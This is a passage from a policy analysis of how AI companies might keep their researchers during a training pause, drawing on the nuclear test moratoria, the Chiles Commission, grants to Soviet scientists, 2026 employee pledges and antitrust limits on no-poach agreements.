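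Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, linked DeepMind's trouble to stricter rules on publishing, including a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. Like the non-compete clauses, the embargo keeps knowledge from competitors. A researcher under both has to wait to publish and then wait again to change jobs, which is a lot to ask of someone who joined to do open scientific work.

Staff would probably resent such clauses most if a company introduced them when it paused. They would have to agree to the new terms just as the value of their equity was in doubt, and they would know that management expected them to leave. New recruits can at least weigh the restriction before accepting the job, but including it only in new contracts would not cover the experienced researchers whose departure the company feared most.

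The clauses can also delay people who leave because their employer is too reckless. Jan Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned from OpenAI over its neglect of safety. A twelve-month restriction would have made him wait until May 2025. A company could waive the wait for anyone moving to a university, a government safety institute or a non-profit, where they would be less likely to help a rival build a stronger model. It would be harder to write a fair exception for someone like Leike, who went to do safety research at a direct competitor.

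## Weapons scientists whose programmes were halted in the United States and the former Soviet Union

The AI training halts of 2026 lasted only a few weeks, so they could not show whether researchers would wait for years. Nuclear weapons designers in the United States went without tests for almost three years from 1958, and again from 1992 in a far longer halt. In the former Soviet Union, weapons scientists' pay and research money collapsed after 1991, and foreign governments worried about who might hire them.

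### Three years without tests, 1958 to 1961

In 1958, President Eisenhower said the United States would stop nuclear testing for a year from October 31 if the Soviet Union began talks on inspections. The halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961. Weapons designers at the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories kept their jobs but could not know when, or whether, the country would need their rare skills again. According to Time's *The Atom*, they got what they could out of old data and developed theories they could not confirm, and some began drifting into other fields.

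William Ogle, who had not missed a US test series, moved to a programme to build nuclear-powered rockets. The halt suited him in some ways, because he had spent more than a quarter of the previous twelve years away from home and now had time for his five children and the house he was building.

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, told the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, that he could maintain the number of weapons staff without much difficulty. But he expected the "more imaginative and ingenious people" to drift away from weapons work, so the same number of staff would achieve less. Some senior scientists had left for fields with a more stable future even before the moratorium.

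Bradbury planned to add about 100 people to the laboratory's work on rockets, reactors and a new way of generating electricity, taking most of them from weapons testing. This kept them at Los Alamos, but he doubted that they would easily return to testing. Within months of the last test, he estimated that the laboratory might need a year or two to regain its 1958 level of skill. Redeployment can therefore keep staff from joining rivals but still slow a restart, because people become attached to their new work.

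Laboratory directors wanted to keep their programmes, so they had an interest in warning that a halt was harmful. The United States resumed testing in Nevada soon after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium and began a large series in the Pacific the next year. These tests don't contradict Bradbury's prediction, which was only that the first new tests would be less sophisticated.

The halt in testing left Edward Teller's laboratory at Livermore with plenty of design work, at least for a year or so. In July 1959, the laboratory called the moratorium the most important factor in its programme, but it also complained of a manpower shortage and wanted about 80 more people to speed up one new type of weapon.

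### The promise to keep scientists in 1963

In the summer of 1963, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the treaty would make the United States less vigilant. They supported it on condition that the government adopt four safeguards: continued underground testing, strong laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring of other countries.

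The safeguard on laboratories was partly a promise to recruit and keep scientists. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* called for modern facilities and research programmes that would "attract, retain and insure the continued application of our human scientific resources". Anthropic's 2023 promise to support a pause covered money and tasks but did not mention keeping researchers.

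President Kennedy accepted the safeguards in a letter to the Senate's leaders, which helped to win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican minority leader. Two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The promise to keep scientists was therefore politically useful as well as practical, because it reassured potential opponents that the country could still reverse its decision. An executive who wants to pause could make a similar promise to directors or investors who fear that the company would never catch up.

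Such a promise also has a drawback for anyone who wants the halt to last, because it preserves a staff with the skills to restart the work and probably an interest in doing so. The Congressional Research Service noted in its 2009 review of the safeguards that supporters of nuclear disarmament might see them as a step in the wrong direction.

The treaty still allowed underground tests, so the laboratories did not have to rely heavily on this promise for almost thirty years. Carl Walske, a Defense Department official, said in 1971 that tests since 1963 had made two new missile systems far more effective than they would otherwise have been. The designers had lost some kinds of experiment but kept their main one. A company that stopped only its riskiest RL training would leave its researchers in a similar position.

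Later presidents could also drop the safeguards. When the Senate debated a complete test ban treaty in 1999, Joseph Biden, then a senator, pointed out that President Clinton's policy statements could not bind his successors, and he wanted to write the safeguards into the Senate's approval of the treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty, so the binding version never took effect. An AI company could similarly drop any promise to its staff about pay or computing power during a pause, as Anthropic did with its original pause pledge.

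### Experiments and computers in place of explosions

The United States carried out a nuclear test in September 1992 and had not carried out another by 2009. Congress at first halted testing for only nine months. In 1993 it created the Stockpile Stewardship Program, whose legal purpose was to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons.

In earlier decades, designers who found a fault in a weapon could specify a correction and have large factories quickly replace the defective parts. After 1992 there were no plans for new weapons, and the existing ones were getting older. Designers had to predict how metals, explosives and other parts would change with age, and choose repairs that a much smaller production system could carry out. They used non-nuclear experiments, computer models and data from past tests.

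The programme gave the designers scientific questions similar to those they already worked on, along with new computers and instruments to answer them. This was a clear improvement on 1959, when staff at Los Alamos were developing theories they could not check. The planned budget was about $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Reserving chips for the permitted experiments of paused AI researchers would apply the same idea on a smaller scale.

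Congress also set up an inquiry into how the weapons programme could recruit and keep experts without testing. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) was usually called the Chiles Commission, after its chairman, the retired admiral Henry Chiles. It found a serious gap in stewardship, because nuclear tests had been the ultimate measure of a designer's competence and nothing else could show as clearly whether a designer's judgement was right.

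Los Alamos and Livermore had to rely on reviewing each other's conclusions instead. The two laboratories had competed throughout the Cold War and still found it hard to share information. The best reviewers were people with test experience, and every year there would be fewer of them. Experiments that stopped short of a nuclear chain reaction exercised only some of the skills needed for a full test. The commission therefore wanted regular checks on whether the country could still carry one out.

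A large training run serves a similar purpose for AI researchers by showing whether ideas that worked in small experiments still work at full scale. After several years without one, a company could have a fully staffed research department and still not know who could lead the next run.

### What the Chiles Commission found

The Chiles Commission spent a year visiting the three national laboratories, the test site and four production plants. It met more than 1,000 staff in about 75 focus groups and interviewed at least 100 people privately. It also sent a survey to about 10,700 people who worked on the stockpile and received 5,733 replies.

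More than 34 percent of the weapons staff were over 50, compared with slightly over 20 percent of scientists and engineers nationally. Among nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, more than 60 percent were between 50 and 65. A new designer had to work with an experienced one for at least five years before working independently, so the laboratories had to hire successors well before the older designers retired.

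The eight sites had almost stopped hiring, and had cut about 23 percent of their staff since 1993. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions, while more than 400 left. That is fewer than 0.3 hires for each departure. The ratio was 0.05 at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which made weapons components, and about 2 at Google DeepMind in 2026.

Managers had cut hiring and offered workers incentives to retire early, as companies often do when they have less work, so these ratios are not evidence that staff fled. The commission thought these measures had cut off the supply of young people and predicted a talent crisis within 15 years unless hiring recovered. In a very long AI pause, a company could make the same mistake by concentrating on its current researchers and training nobody to replace them.

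Ordinary turnover alone would make this a problem. If a company lost 18 percent of its frontier researchers every year, the rate implied by the older OpenAI figures, 37 of every 100 would remain after five years. At Anthropic's implied rate of 11 percent, 56 would. Losses among senior staff might be smaller, because these rates describe fairly recent hires. But without large training runs, the company could not train replacements.

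The remaining staff also rated 24 features of a job in the survey, about six years after the last test. They scored each feature from 1 to 10, once for importance and once for how well their employer provided it. The table compares Los Alamos with the Kansas City Plant, a production site whose staff were much less confident about the future of their jobs.

| Feature of the job | Importance at Los Alamos | How well Los Alamos provided it | Importance at Kansas City | How well Kansas City provided it |
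|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting and challenging work | 9.0 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Job security | 8.6 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Salary | 8.5 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Chance of promotion | 7.8 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| Chance to make a nationally important contribution | 7.6 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

Staff surveyed at Los Alamos still found their work fairly interesting, and they were nearly as satisfied with its national importance as they wanted to be. They were much less happy about pay and promotion. Their views of the work itself are encouraging evidence that substitute work can satisfy researchers for years. However, the survey may have missed people who had already left because they found stewardship dull.

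The chance to publish mattered little to most weapons staff, who gave it an average importance of 5.2, but people with doctorates rated it 7.3. A company that pauses might therefore make redeployment more attractive by letting its researchers publish what they learn, if this wouldn't help rivals build stronger models.

Morale suffered because staff doubted that the country would stay committed to nuclear weapons, that their own site would remain open, and that their jobs were safe. The commission said these doubts gave the programme the image of a "sunset industry". President Clinton had publicly called a reliable stockpile a supreme national interest, but many staff remained sceptical after a decade of job cuts. An AI company that praised its researchers' safety work while cutting the budget for it could expect the same scepticism.

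Recruitment had also suffered. After the laboratories had gone years without serious hiring, many engineering students no longer knew of them, and those who did know of them did not expect challenging design work. Starting offers to computer science graduates had risen 12 percent in a year, but the Energy Department's rules limited what its contractors could pay. While they waited for security clearances, new recruits sometimes did work unrelated to the job they had accepted. The commission called the market a "war for talent", a phrase it borrowed from the consulting firm McKinsey.

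### Recommendations, including a reserve of former staff

The Chiles Commission made 12 recommendations. It asked the president and Congress to tell staff clearly and repeatedly that their mission would last, and asked Congress to commit money for several years at a time. Many of the computers and instruments that staff needed took years to build, so scientists had to believe that the money would still be there when the equipment was ready. The commission also asked the Energy Department to finish a long-term plan of work, so that each site's managers could see how many people they would need.

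Other recommendations were to let contractors offer competitive salaries without asking the department each time, to simplify the department's management, and to have retired designers teach new ones. The existing management had left some staff feeling that pleasing supervisors mattered as much as doing the job. Younger staff complained that retirees too often wanted to do the work themselves.

The most unusual proposal was a reserve of people who had left the weapons programme, modelled on the military reserves. Members would keep their security clearances and return for a week or two each year to do real work beside current staff. The government would pay them for that time and for being ready to return in an emergency. The commission wanted the reserve only for jobs that took years to learn.

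A company that paused could copy the idea cheaply. Employing 50 former researchers for two weeks, at salaries of $500,000 a year, would cost slightly less than $1 million, plus any retainer. The arrangement might suit people who had left for universities or non-profit organisations, but it would not work for anyone who had joined a competitor, because neither company would want them moving between the two research teams.

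The recommendation to promise a lasting mission is harder for an AI company to copy. Stewardship could offer staff a whole career because the government expected to keep its weapons for decades. A company in a temporary pause wants researchers to take the substitute work seriously but return to frontier training later. Researchers have little reason to commit to the new work if the company says the pause will soon end, but those who joined to build frontier models may leave if it says the new work is permanent.

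### Later assessments of the laboratories

Problems continued after the commission reported. The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) told the Senate it had found "deep morale and personnel problems". The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) cited an earlier finding that the laboratories struggled to keep their best technical staff because of attractive jobs in the private sector and uncertainty about the programme's future.

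The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, was more positive. Its *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) judged that contractors at the eight weapons sites had generally effective methods for recruiting and keeping critically skilled workers. But about 37 percent of these workers were at or near retirement age, and contractors still faced slow security clearances and a shrinking pool of trained applicants. The GAO's figure and the commission's cover different groups, so comparing them does not show whether the workforce had become older or younger.

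The scientists' skills also had other uses. USIP's *In the Eyes of the Experts* notes that efforts to stop nuclear terrorism and the spread of weapons needed experts from the weapons programme, and calls the programme's problems "not insurmountable". People who know how to train frontier models could likewise help detect companies that break an agreement not to train them.

The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) reported that the government and private industry were still losing many nuclear specialists to retirement and struggling to recruit and keep others. Such warnings have continued for more than 25 years. They suggest that retaining experts through an open-ended halt is a permanent expense, even if early efforts succeed.

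### Paying former Soviet weapons scientists for civilian research

In Russia, the main problem was a lack of money. Scientists' salaries plummeted after 1991, and little research funding remained. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* explains that people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons had a stronger reason and more opportunity to sell their knowledge. Western officials worried especially about Iran and North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association.

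The United States and other governments responded partly by paying these people to do civilian research. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow and a similar centre in Kiev gave scientists and engineers research grants so that they would not sell what they knew (Congressional Research Service, 2005). A grant gave a weapons scientist an income and let her go on using her training without emigrating or working for a hostile government.

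Unlike garden leave, grants like these pay people to work, and someone who gets interested in a civilian project has another reason to stay. But the grants alone could not keep knowledge secret. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage. Fuchs was a physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the first American atomic bomb project. A scientist could also pass on information while travelling or over the internet, without changing jobs.

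Parrish and Robinson (2000) reported that knowledge was increasingly spreading through the training of foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union, rather than through emigration. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security. AI researchers can similarly pass on their methods during job interviews.

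Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reports that few weapons specialists had sold secrets by 2000, but that tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Dezhina and Graham (2002) add that many of Russia's leading scientists took top positions in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Some secret sales may have gone undetected, so Schweitzer's judgement covers only the known cases. Even so, the scientists seem to have been much more willing to take ordinary lawful jobs than to help a dangerous government, which was what Western governments had feared.

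### What Russian scientists said they would do

In 2005, Deborah Yarsike Ball of the Livermore laboratory and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, published *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. They used a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to try to measure the danger that such scientists would work for rogue states, and to find out whether Western aid reduced it.

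About 20 percent, or roughly 120 people, said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while those who had received Russian grants were not.

Western programmes may have chosen scientists who were already less tempted to leave, for example because they had better connections or prospects. The result for Russian grants is some evidence against this, since Russian funders presumably also favoured successful scientists. Western grants may have paid more, lasted longer or brought contact with foreign colleagues. If the contact mattered, a company might do more to keep paused researchers by giving them interesting collaborators than by paying them a bonus to wait.

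Saying one would consider a job is also very different from taking it. If one in five Russian weapons scientists had gone to work for such a state, there would have been far more known cases. Some people may also have hidden their real intentions from the interviewers, which would make the 20 percent figure too low. The same caution applies to the OpenAI staff's threat to resign in 2023.

A survey like this could still help an AI company compare groups of researchers. An anonymous survey before and during a pause could show whether researchers with good substitute projects were less interested in outside offers than those without. The company would have to convince staff that their answers were anonymous.

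### Emergency grants and who stayed in science

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) provides stronger evidence that money can keep researchers working, though the study was not about weapons. The financier George Soros funded grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists shortly after the Soviet Union ended. Comparing all recipients with all non-recipients would be misleading, because the recipients were probably better scientists to begin with.

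Ganguli avoided most of this problem by using the formula that decided who was eligible for a grant. Suppose the cutoff were 10 points. A scientist with 10 points and one with 9 are likely to be very similar, except that only the first gets the money. If their careers then differ sharply, the grant is probably the reason. The comparison works as long as scientists could not adjust their scores to get just above the cutoff.

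*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011), an earlier version of the study, describes how Ganguli matched the scientists to a large database of academic publications, which showed what they published and where they worked. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cut-off and made them significantly more likely to remain in science. The effects were long-lasting.

These results apply to scientists close to the cutoff, which seriously limits their relevance to AI companies. The people a company most fears losing are far above any such cutoff and have many other choices. Remaining in science also doesn't mean remaining in Russia or with the same employer. A grant that enabled a physicist to keep publishing might even have helped her find a job abroad.

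Other studies had found that scientific grants made almost no difference. Ganguli argues that these grants did because there was so little other funding at the time. For a scientist with almost no research budget, a grant could determine whether she stayed in science or became a trader. An extra few thousand dollars will not have the same effect on an AI researcher who earns $2 million a year. Doubling the pay of 500 such researchers would cost $1 billion a year.

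Even a rich AI researcher depends on an employer for computing power, so a modest allocation of chips might do more for her than a modest bonus. Chips may therefore be a closer parallel than bonuses to the grants given to Soviet scientists, which did more for them when other research money had disappeared. Nobody has tested this during an AI pause.

### Rivals, wealth and the law

Like frontier AI researchers, weapons scientists have scarce knowledge that they learned mostly on the job and that others could misuse. But an American bomb designer who disliked stewardship could not take her skills to a private competitor, because no company in the country could lawfully build nuclear weapons. Helping a foreign government build them would have been a serious crime. She could have moved to a software company for better pay, but only by leaving her field.

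The test ban also covered both design laboratories. Someone who left Los Alamos for Livermore in 1993 still could not test a weapon, and her knowledge stayed within the same government programme. When OpenAI halted its training in September 2026, a researcher who wanted to continue similar work could legally look for it at another company, perhaps for more money. The long record of the weapons laboratories is therefore better evidence about a halt that applies to every developer than about a company that pauses alone.

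Soviet scientists had more possible employers, but the ones that worried Western governments were unattractive to most people. Moving to North Korea meant leaving home, and possibly family, for a dictatorship. An AI researcher can often join a rival employer in the same city and keep her friends, house and reputation. She gives up much less by moving, so a grant or substitute project that was enough to keep a Russian physicist at home might not stop her from leaving.

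Many Soviet scientists left research because they could not live on their pay. Few AI researchers would have to leave a pausing company for that reason, but it would take a very large grant to keep a rich one who had decided to go.

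## Slowing down together: employee pledges, company coordination and competition law

In 2026, AI researchers and executives discussed ways for competing companies to slow down together. Their main reason was safety, but a joint slowdown would also make it easier for companies to keep staff, because a rival that has slowed down has less to offer them. No AI company has had this advantage in a pause. US nuclear weapons designers' employers had it when the country stopped testing, because the halt covered every lawful employer in the field.

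### What changes when rivals slow down too

In the earlier calculation, a pause at one company left the researcher with $1.55 million a year if she stayed and $1.8 million if she moved. Suppose the rival pauses too, and the $1.7 million of equity in its $2.2 million offer also loses 30 percent. The offer is then worth $1.69 million, or $1.29 million after the cost of moving, so she stays. Even a drop of about 15 percent in the rival's shares would be enough to keep her.

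The joint pause saves her employer the $250,000 top-up, but it does so by making both jobs worse. It also stops rivals from attracting her with computing power, since they can't promise her a place on a large training run if none of them is training.

A single company that carries on can reverse the result.

| What the other companies do | Staying is worth | Her best move is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
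| All of them pause, and their equity loses 30% | $1.55M | $1.29M | She stays |
| One carries on, and its equity keeps its value | $1.55M | $1.80M | She leaves |
| One carries on, and its equity gains 20% | $1.55M | $2.14M | She leaves |

The case in the last row is plausible because a company that keeps training while its competitors wait may soon have the best model on the market. Her employer would then have to add $590,000 a year to keep her, more than twice what it would have to add if it had paused alone and rivals' shares had stayed the same.

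Even so, one company can hire only so many people. Suppose five companies each have 500 such researchers and room for 200 more. If one pauses, its 500 researchers have 800 places to choose from. If four pause, 2,000 researchers compete for 200 places, so no more than 10 percent can leave. The company still hiring could also offer less, and she would stay once its package fell below $1.95 million. But it would probably hire the best people, and their knowledge of four competitors' methods could be very valuable to it.

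### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

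The statement eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mark Chen, who had worked "around the clock" in 2025 to stop Meta from hiring OpenAI's researchers, signed it, as did several of Meta's research leaders. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024, also signed.

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff that had signed by the evening of July 28.

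| Company | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, and more people signed later. LinkedIn's totals come from users' own profiles, so they can include contractors and former employees. Anthropic reported 5,300 employees two months later, which suggests its LinkedIn figure was slightly too high, but using 5,300 would raise its share only to 10.3 percent.

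A bigger problem is that the staff totals include salespeople, lawyers and office managers, whom rivals wouldn't hire to train models, so the share of capabilities researchers who signed could be much higher or lower than the share of all staff. Zvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4 percent of the best-known names had signed. He also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

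Most people risked little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees of either company who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their employer.

The signatories also disagreed about what should follow. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while a colleague who signed said he did not favour stopping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". Zvi praised the wording because people could sign it without believing it was time to slow down. The wording helped attract signatures, but it makes them weaker evidence that the signatories would accept a slowdown.

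The statement shows that many researchers at competing companies, including very senior researchers, want a joint slowdown to be possible. An executive who ordered one would probably find influential supporters among the staff. The statement does not show how many researchers would turn down a rival's offer if only their own company paused, a step whose disadvantages the signatories described as too great.

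Opinion may have hardened since. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, summarises reporting from late November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had come to believe their strongest internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A pause would give those who want to stop training a reason to stay, though neither group's size is known.

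### A pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes that researchers promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company make the same promise. The post does not specify K or N. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the companies that might have to take part.

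The author took the idea partly from biologists who voluntarily stopped work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Nobody has to walk out until enough others have agreed to. This condition is meant to help researchers who have concerns but feel powerless alone.

Researchers would sign with their real names and prove where they worked. The organisers would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect, and meanwhile publish a running count for each company under a label such as "Org A". Signatories could therefore see that a walkout was near and prepare for it. But the labels would not identify the companies, so a researcher could not tell whether hers was the one still short of signatures.

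Once the pledge took effect, signatories could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The researcher in the example would give up $500,000 if she took three months of unpaid leave and her shares stopped vesting, but she would lose no money by doing safety research at work unless the company dismissed her.

Requiring enough signatures at every company protects signatories from helping a rival that carries on, but it lets any one company's staff block the walkout. If each of the seven companies independently had an 80 percent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would reach it would be 21 percent. If five were enough, the chance would rise to 85 percent, but as many as two companies might continue at full speed and hire from the rest. In practice, the chances would not be independent, because many signatures at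 one company could encourage people at another to sign.

Researchers who walk out against their managers' wishes could lose their jobs. US federal labour law protects many strikes over pay and working conditions, but it is unclear whether it would protect a walkout intended to slow down an industry. About two-thirds of top AI researchers in the US were educated elsewhere, according to a talent tracker cited in the post. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor. The same rule makes resigning during an ordinary pause riskier for them, so it probably helps companies keep them.

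Organisers need to verify that a signatory works at OpenAI, for example, but checking a work email address might alert the company. The author had no complete solution and doubted that any method would be free of risk. Signatories would also need a way to withdraw, especially after changing jobs. Researchers in China might face closer government scrutiny and penalties beyond losing their jobs.

The author proposed surveying frontier staff to find out whether anyone would sign. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner. The author had not run it and was looking for someone else to take over the project, so nobody yet knows what N might be achievable. A survey would also be useful to companies, since researchers who would join a three-month walkout are unlikely to resign because of a three-month pause.

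One commenter objected that progress might depend more on chips and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The author replied that people generally thought companies still needed their researchers, but accepted that researchers might not be able to make a large difference for much longer. The commenter also estimated that the developers he considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long halt would fail unless xAI's staff joined.

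If the pledge worked, it would solve part of the companies' retention problem without any agreement between them. At least N people at each rival would have stopped too, and any signatory a rival hired would have publicly promised not to do the job. But N people could be a small part of a company with thousands of staff, and only their reputations would hold signatories to the promise.

### Amodei's call and the answers to it

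On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that the industry should slow down when safeguards cannot keep up. He had thought similar proposals made little sense in 2023, when models were much weaker. Business Standard described his plan as having three stages. First, independent evaluators would get access to each company similar to an employee's. Then American companies would adopt common standards. Finally, governments would reach international agreements, perhaps including a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

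Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would accept such evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns xAI's successor SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his suggestion that competitors review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his proposal for a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supported slowing down, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

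NPR did not list Mark Zuckerberg among the supporters, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. Meta's position matters for retention because in 2025 it made some of the largest offers to other companies' researchers. If Meta did not slow down, it could give researchers at companies that did a reason to leave.

Smaller developers objected openly. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most computing power and money. The search company Perplexity said people should be sceptical of any company that asks for regulation protecting its market position. David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best American ones and feared that a freeze would preserve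 the gap. Like the leaders they criticise, these companies have a commercial interest in the argument. They also have little reason to turn away researchers who lose their usual work in a slowdown.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX". His opposition makes it harder to bring in reluctant companies, because their competitors, unlike a government, cannot compel them to slow down.

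By the end of November, according to Ya Libnan, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model to develop the next one, and wanted the government to be able to block training or releases. Even if a 90-day wait stopped all of the researcher's work, it would cost her only about $111,000 at the earlier rate, and her company's rivals would have to wait too. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could absorb its fixed costs more easily than small ones.

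Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for its rivals. He called the delay "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A commenter on that piece noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

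A short delay evidently does not have to lower a company's share price, so the 30 percent fall assumed in the example may be wrong. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the researcher's equity rose that much, staying would be worth about $2.24 million and she would have no financial reason to leave. Nobody has shown that the delay caused the rise, and newly listed shares move a lot anyway. Investors might also react very differently to a year-long halt.

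Amodei also puts pressure on competitors through recruiting. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi suspects that some candidates name such a practice to seem a good cultural fit. If Amodei is right, researchers who favour a slowdown could encourage one by choosing where to work, but only while the companies are competing to hire them.

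### Why companies can't agree not to hire each other's staff

A no-poach agreement would be the most direct way to keep researchers from leaving for rivals because of a pause. It would also remove most of a researcher's bargaining power by eliminating rivals' offers. Her employer could then pay her far less than $1.55 million, because her best alternative might be a job outside the field. For that reason, US law treats a simple agreement between competing employers not to recruit each other's staff as illegal, whatever its purpose.

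In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to make unsolicited calls to one another's employees. The companies settled without a fine and promised to stop. Employees then brought a class action on behalf of about 64,000 technical workers. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. A judge rejected a $324.5 million offer from Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel as too low in 2014, then approved $415 million in 2015, or about $6,500 per worker before legal fees. The agreements mostly covered unsolicited calls, and a complete ban on hiring would have restricted workers more.

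The Justice Department said in 2016 that it would treat no-poach agreements as crimes. It has had mixed results in court. A jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive in 2022, and the next year a judge acquitted six aerospace managers before their case reached the jury. But the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) repeated the warning in guidelines issued in January 2025. The following month the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, set up a labour task force whose targets include no-poach agreements. Workers can also sue for three times their losses, which could be very large given what frontier AI researchers earn.

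Competition law allows a company to decide not to recruit from a competitor that has paused, as long as it has not agreed with anyone to do so. If it announced the policy and invited others to follow, regulators might treat this as an attempt to form an agreement. Courts judge a hiring restriction more leniently when a genuine joint project needs it. Two companies that lent researchers to a shared safety project might be able to agree not to recruit those particular people while it lasted. They could not use the project to justify a ban on hiring from one another's RL teams.

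The exemptions that AI companies have sought would probably not change this, because the requests, as reported, were not about hiring. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for broad protection so that they could slow development together. Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

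Current and former officials doubted that the companies needed an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient and offered to meet with any frontier company that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

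These officials had a point about sharing safety information. In 2014 the two agencies said that companies could usually exchange technical details of cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq cautions that this does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which is closer to agreeing on how much to produce. A company could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. If Congress ordered a slowdown, the companies would not need to agree on one, and rivals' job offers would become less attractive even without restrictions on hiring.

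### The lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down

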